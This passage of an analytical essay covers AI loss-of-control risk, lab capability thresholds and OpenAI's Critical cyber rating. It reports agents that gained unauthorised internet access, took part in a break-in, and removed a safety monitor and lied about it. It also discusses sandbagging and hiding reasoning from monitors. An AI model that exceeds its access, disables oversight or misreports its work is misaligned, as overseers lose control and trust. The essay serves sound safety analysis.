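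Greenblatt has already underestimated how fast AI would move along his horizontal axis. According to Zvi, he had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The more dangerous levels may therefore arrive sooner than he thought, though this doesn't mean his danger estimates are too low.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six claims, starting with people building sufficiently capable systems by 2070 and ending with misaligned systems causing a catastrophe. He got about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. If we assume such systems are built by 2070, which he gave a 65% chance, the original figure becomes about 8%. This is between Greenblatt's last two estimates, but Carlsmith was estimating what would actually happen, including people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

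Greenblatt's figures are for a company that makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. Precautions should lower the danger at every level, but if they work best on weak systems, they also make it rise more steeply. For example, if precautions removed 99% of the danger at the first level, 90% at the second and 50% at the third, the three figures would become 0.0025%, 0.5% and 12.5%. The danger would rise 200-fold and then 25-fold, instead of 20-fold and then 5-fold.

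People disagree about how much precautions can achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and argues that good choices can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, but he is right that anyone estimating the danger has to specify what people are doing about it.

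### Turning the curve into steps

AI companies set capability thresholds to decide when to add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it could create a new kind of route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

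Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table paraphrases the thresholds most relevant to losing control of AI, from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

| Company and threshold | What a model has to be able to do |
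|---|---|
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Do research better than people, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown holes in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, without human help |
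| Anthropic, AI research | Fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning level 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning level 2 | The same, even when people monitor its reasoning |

OpenAI says that Critical self-improvement could overwhelm its oversight and create "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself". Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for sabotage, which depends on a system's abilities, how much access it has, and how heavily people rely on it.

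Greenblatt's curve puts the danger at about 0.1% when research speed doubles, which is Anthropic's threshold, and at about 0.9% when it increases fivefold, which is OpenAI's. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. On 7 August, after test results from the previous few days, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. In September, it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

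The rating required judgement because the evidence was uncertain. Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network every time, but it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges and couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, which doesn't fit easily with exploiting "many hardened" systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which makes sense when underestimating a model could do far more harm than overestimating it.

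The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August, the company paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, but continued other work. It may have counted the new requirements as the safeguards the framework calls for. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

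Two models at the same capability level can also differ in how dangerous they are, depending largely on who can use them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for approved security experts, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary version responded to 1.5%. Both models are at the High capability level.

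### What the steps can miss

A model can be dangerous without reaching any single threshold. Suppose an escape requires three independent skills, and a company sets its threshold for each at a 50% success rate. One model succeeds at each skill 20% of the time and its successor 45% of the time. Neither model reaches a threshold, but the chance of succeeding at all three rises from 0.8% to 9%.

OpenAI's framework considers some combinations of skills. It warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's protection against every other risk. OpenAI also studies self-replication, hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards, but the framework sets no High or Critical levels for them. Its definition of self-replication excludes replication that relies on skills it tracks elsewhere,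 such as hacking, so an agent that spreads by breaking into computers would count only under cybersecurity.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends paying more attention to where people use a system, what it can access and what it has permission to do. Researchers don't yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control, but companies can already restrict access. The July break-in supports this advice, because Sol took part in the attack even though it was below Critical, and OpenAI had not been monitoring every test that used tools.

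If the curve is steep, a new model can also cross several thresholds at once. Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, so if a company had set thresholds at success in 20% and 80% of runs, Astra would have crossed both in a single release. Testing more often during training would help, and so would setting the first threshold well below the point where the danger becomes serious.

Test results give a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better tools or pay for more attempts, the model may deliberately do badly, and a short run of failures may be bad luck. OpenAI's framework recommends using a cautious upper estimate if testers can't overcome deliberate underperformance.

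### Finding a scale for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers share limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss discussed earlier. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more between 0.68 and 0.7.

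Loss has a serious weakness as a scale for danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it leaves out everything a model later learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives the figures he published, including scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
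|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan prefers to combine capability scores with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Without those predictions, developers can't tell how far below a dangerous ability they should set a limit.

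OpenAI has not proposed a first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Amodei wants a government agency to set capability thresholds by law, but he gives no values for them either, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### How much warning people would get

Like *The Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that safety methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to take over, however well they worked on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair by hand once it is in space.

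In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that people wouldn't get a second chance after a takeover, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones.

Greenblatt expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall danger is high, so people might catch misaligned systems, and learn from them, while those systems are still fairly weak. He is less confident of this if people can still read models' reasoning, because misalignment might then appear only in very capable systems. But he considers that case much safer overall.

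Events in 2026 are good evidence that developers can learn from failures. In July, OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face 12 days after they first gained access to the internet. In September, its new monitoring system flagged an agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI can now stop a model within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene and trains its most capable models without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

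The same record shows how easily people can fail to act on a warning. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble in May and June but let the tests continue. The September agent got out through a mistake in the network settings that the repairs after July had missed. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

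The systems in these failures also left plenty of evidence. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading what models write as they reason, and a system capable of taking over might hide its plans from them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to have the company's strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. This finds weaknesses before a model exploits them unprompted, but it can't find those that only a stronger model would discover. So the evidence supports Christiano's claim that people can learn from early failures, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that the lessons will stop working at a higher level of capability.

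The steeper the curve, the fewer generations of models people can learn from. Greenblatt's scale measures capability by research speed, so the time between generations also shrinks as capability rises. At ten times the old speed, AI research would make two and a half years' worth of progress during a three-month safety review.

Slower development could give people more time at each level of capability without changing how dangerous each level is. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Two weeks is long enough to investigate an incident like the one in September, but organisations take about six weeks to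 finish installing security patches.
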